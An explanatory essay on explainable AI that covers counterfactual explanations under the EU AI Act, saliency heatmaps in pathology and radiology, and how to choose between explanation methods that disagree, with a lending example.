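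Wachter and colleagues made the legal case for counterfactuals in 2017. They argued that a person needs to understand why a decision went against them, have grounds to contest it, and know what would have to change to get a better result. A counterfactual can help with all three without the company publishing its model.

Günther and colleagues prove that a local explanation of a complex model may reveal almost nothing about its other decisions. They find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc methods could be appropriate under Article 86 without extra information. They also cite 2022 work by Sebastian Bordt and co-authors, who concluded that post-hoc explanations do not serve their purpose in many legal contexts. A provider with an interest in the outcome can produce misleading explanations that outsiders find hard to audit afterwards.

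Which side is right depends on how the person wants to use the explanation. A counterfactual that mentions a debt is useful to someone who never had that debt, even if they can't learn from it how the model treats other applicants. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know that, and a single explanation is poor evidence of it. A regulator could get better evidence by querying the model with many pairs of applications that differ only in the relevant characteristic and checking for features that stand in for it.

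Lenders can also avoid post-hoc explanations altogether by using an interpretable model. Günther and colleagues mention Cynthia Rudin's 2019 call for people to stop using such explanations, partly because she considers them often wrong. In a linear scorecard without interactions, each factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by its difference from the reference, so the problem in the table above cannot arise, although the lender still has to choose the reference. Zest AI objects that some interpretable models are less accurate and still hard to understand without a computer, though it has a commercial interest in the alternative.

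### Heatmaps in pathology and radiology

Most diagnostic software falls outside Article 86, because the AI Act treats it as high-risk under the rules for medical devices. According to Innani and colleagues, neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor Europe's CE marking system specifies how much evidence about explanations is enough. They propose that pictures alone might be enough for low-risk uses, such as sorting slides before a pathologist sees them. High-risk uses would need several explanation methods and tests across hospitals.

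Their own recommendations for pathology, based on a survey of more than 100 studies, depend on the question.

| Question | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| Where did the model focus? | Grad-CAM or attention maps; LIME or RISE for a closed vendor model |
| How much did each feature contribute? | Integrated Gradients and similar methods; SHAP if the features are meaningful in themselves, such as cell counts |
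| Does this region really affect the output? | Occlusion or RISE |
| Is this case close to the decision boundary? | Counterfactuals |

For occlusion and RISE, the advice is to blur the region, fill it with neighbouring tissue, or shift its colours to imitate staining differences, instead of covering it with a solid colour. These tests show that the region affects the model's output under that particular change, which is stronger evidence than an untested heatmap, but they don't show that the region is medically relevant.

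Innani and colleagues distinguish whether a heatmap makes medical sense from whether it is right about the model. A heatmap that highlights the edge of a slide makes no medical sense, but it may correctly show what the model relies on, in which case it reveals a fault in the model. Researchers who judge heatmaps by whether they look reasonable risk rejecting the ones that reveal such faults, which are the most important.

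In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did very well on images from the sources they had trained on and much worse on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. When the researchers altered the images, for example by swapping these markers between X-rays, the networks' outputs changed.

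The researchers used the saliency maps to decide where to look, then confirmed the fault by altering the images. They already suspected a fault because of the poor results on outside images, and the markers were easy to see and name. This made their task much easier than the one Adebayo and colleagues set, in which explanations did not help users find signals they had no reason to suspect. One successful case also can't show how often heatmaps expose faults, because a fault that every heatmap misses may never be discovered.

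Doctors disagree about whether explanations should be compulsory. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, rated performance and the ability to generalise as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. On this view, a tool proven in clinical trials doesn't need an explanation for every prediction. Marzyeh Ghassemi and co-authors go further and argue that current methods often give false hope when people use them for decisions about individual patients. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, in which explanations matter most for new tools and high-stakes decisions. Trials can show that a tool works on average, but a hospital with different scanners or patients still has reason to check whether the tool relies on faulty cues.

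### Choosing when methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues asked people how they choose between conflicting explanations. Most used an arbitrary rule or had none, but their answers aren't evidence of how well the choices turned out. Computing time also affects which method people use. Innani and colleagues say that most researchers favour quicker methods such as Grad-CAM because the more faithful ones often take hours for a single pathology slide.

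One recommendation is to report at least one gradient method and one perturbation method, such as LIME or RISE, and to describe any disagreement. Under this recommendation, two methods highlighting the same region counts as stronger evidence, and a disagreement is a reason for a pathologist to look again. This is better than showing only the favourite method, but the pair needs to be chosen carefully. SmoothGrad and C-LIME would satisfy the recommendation, but for smooth models they are mathematically guaranteed to agree once there are enough samples, so their agreement confirms very little. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP can disagree even when both are working correctly, because they measure different quantities.

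A pathologist can leave a disagreement open and examine the tissue, but a lender generally has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and its reasons have to fit on a short list. It therefore makes sense for the lender to fix its method and reference in advance and record why it chose them. It can also calculate the reasons with a second reasonable reference and record every case in which the main reason changes, so that anyone reviewing a complaint later knows that the stated reason depended on the choice of reference.
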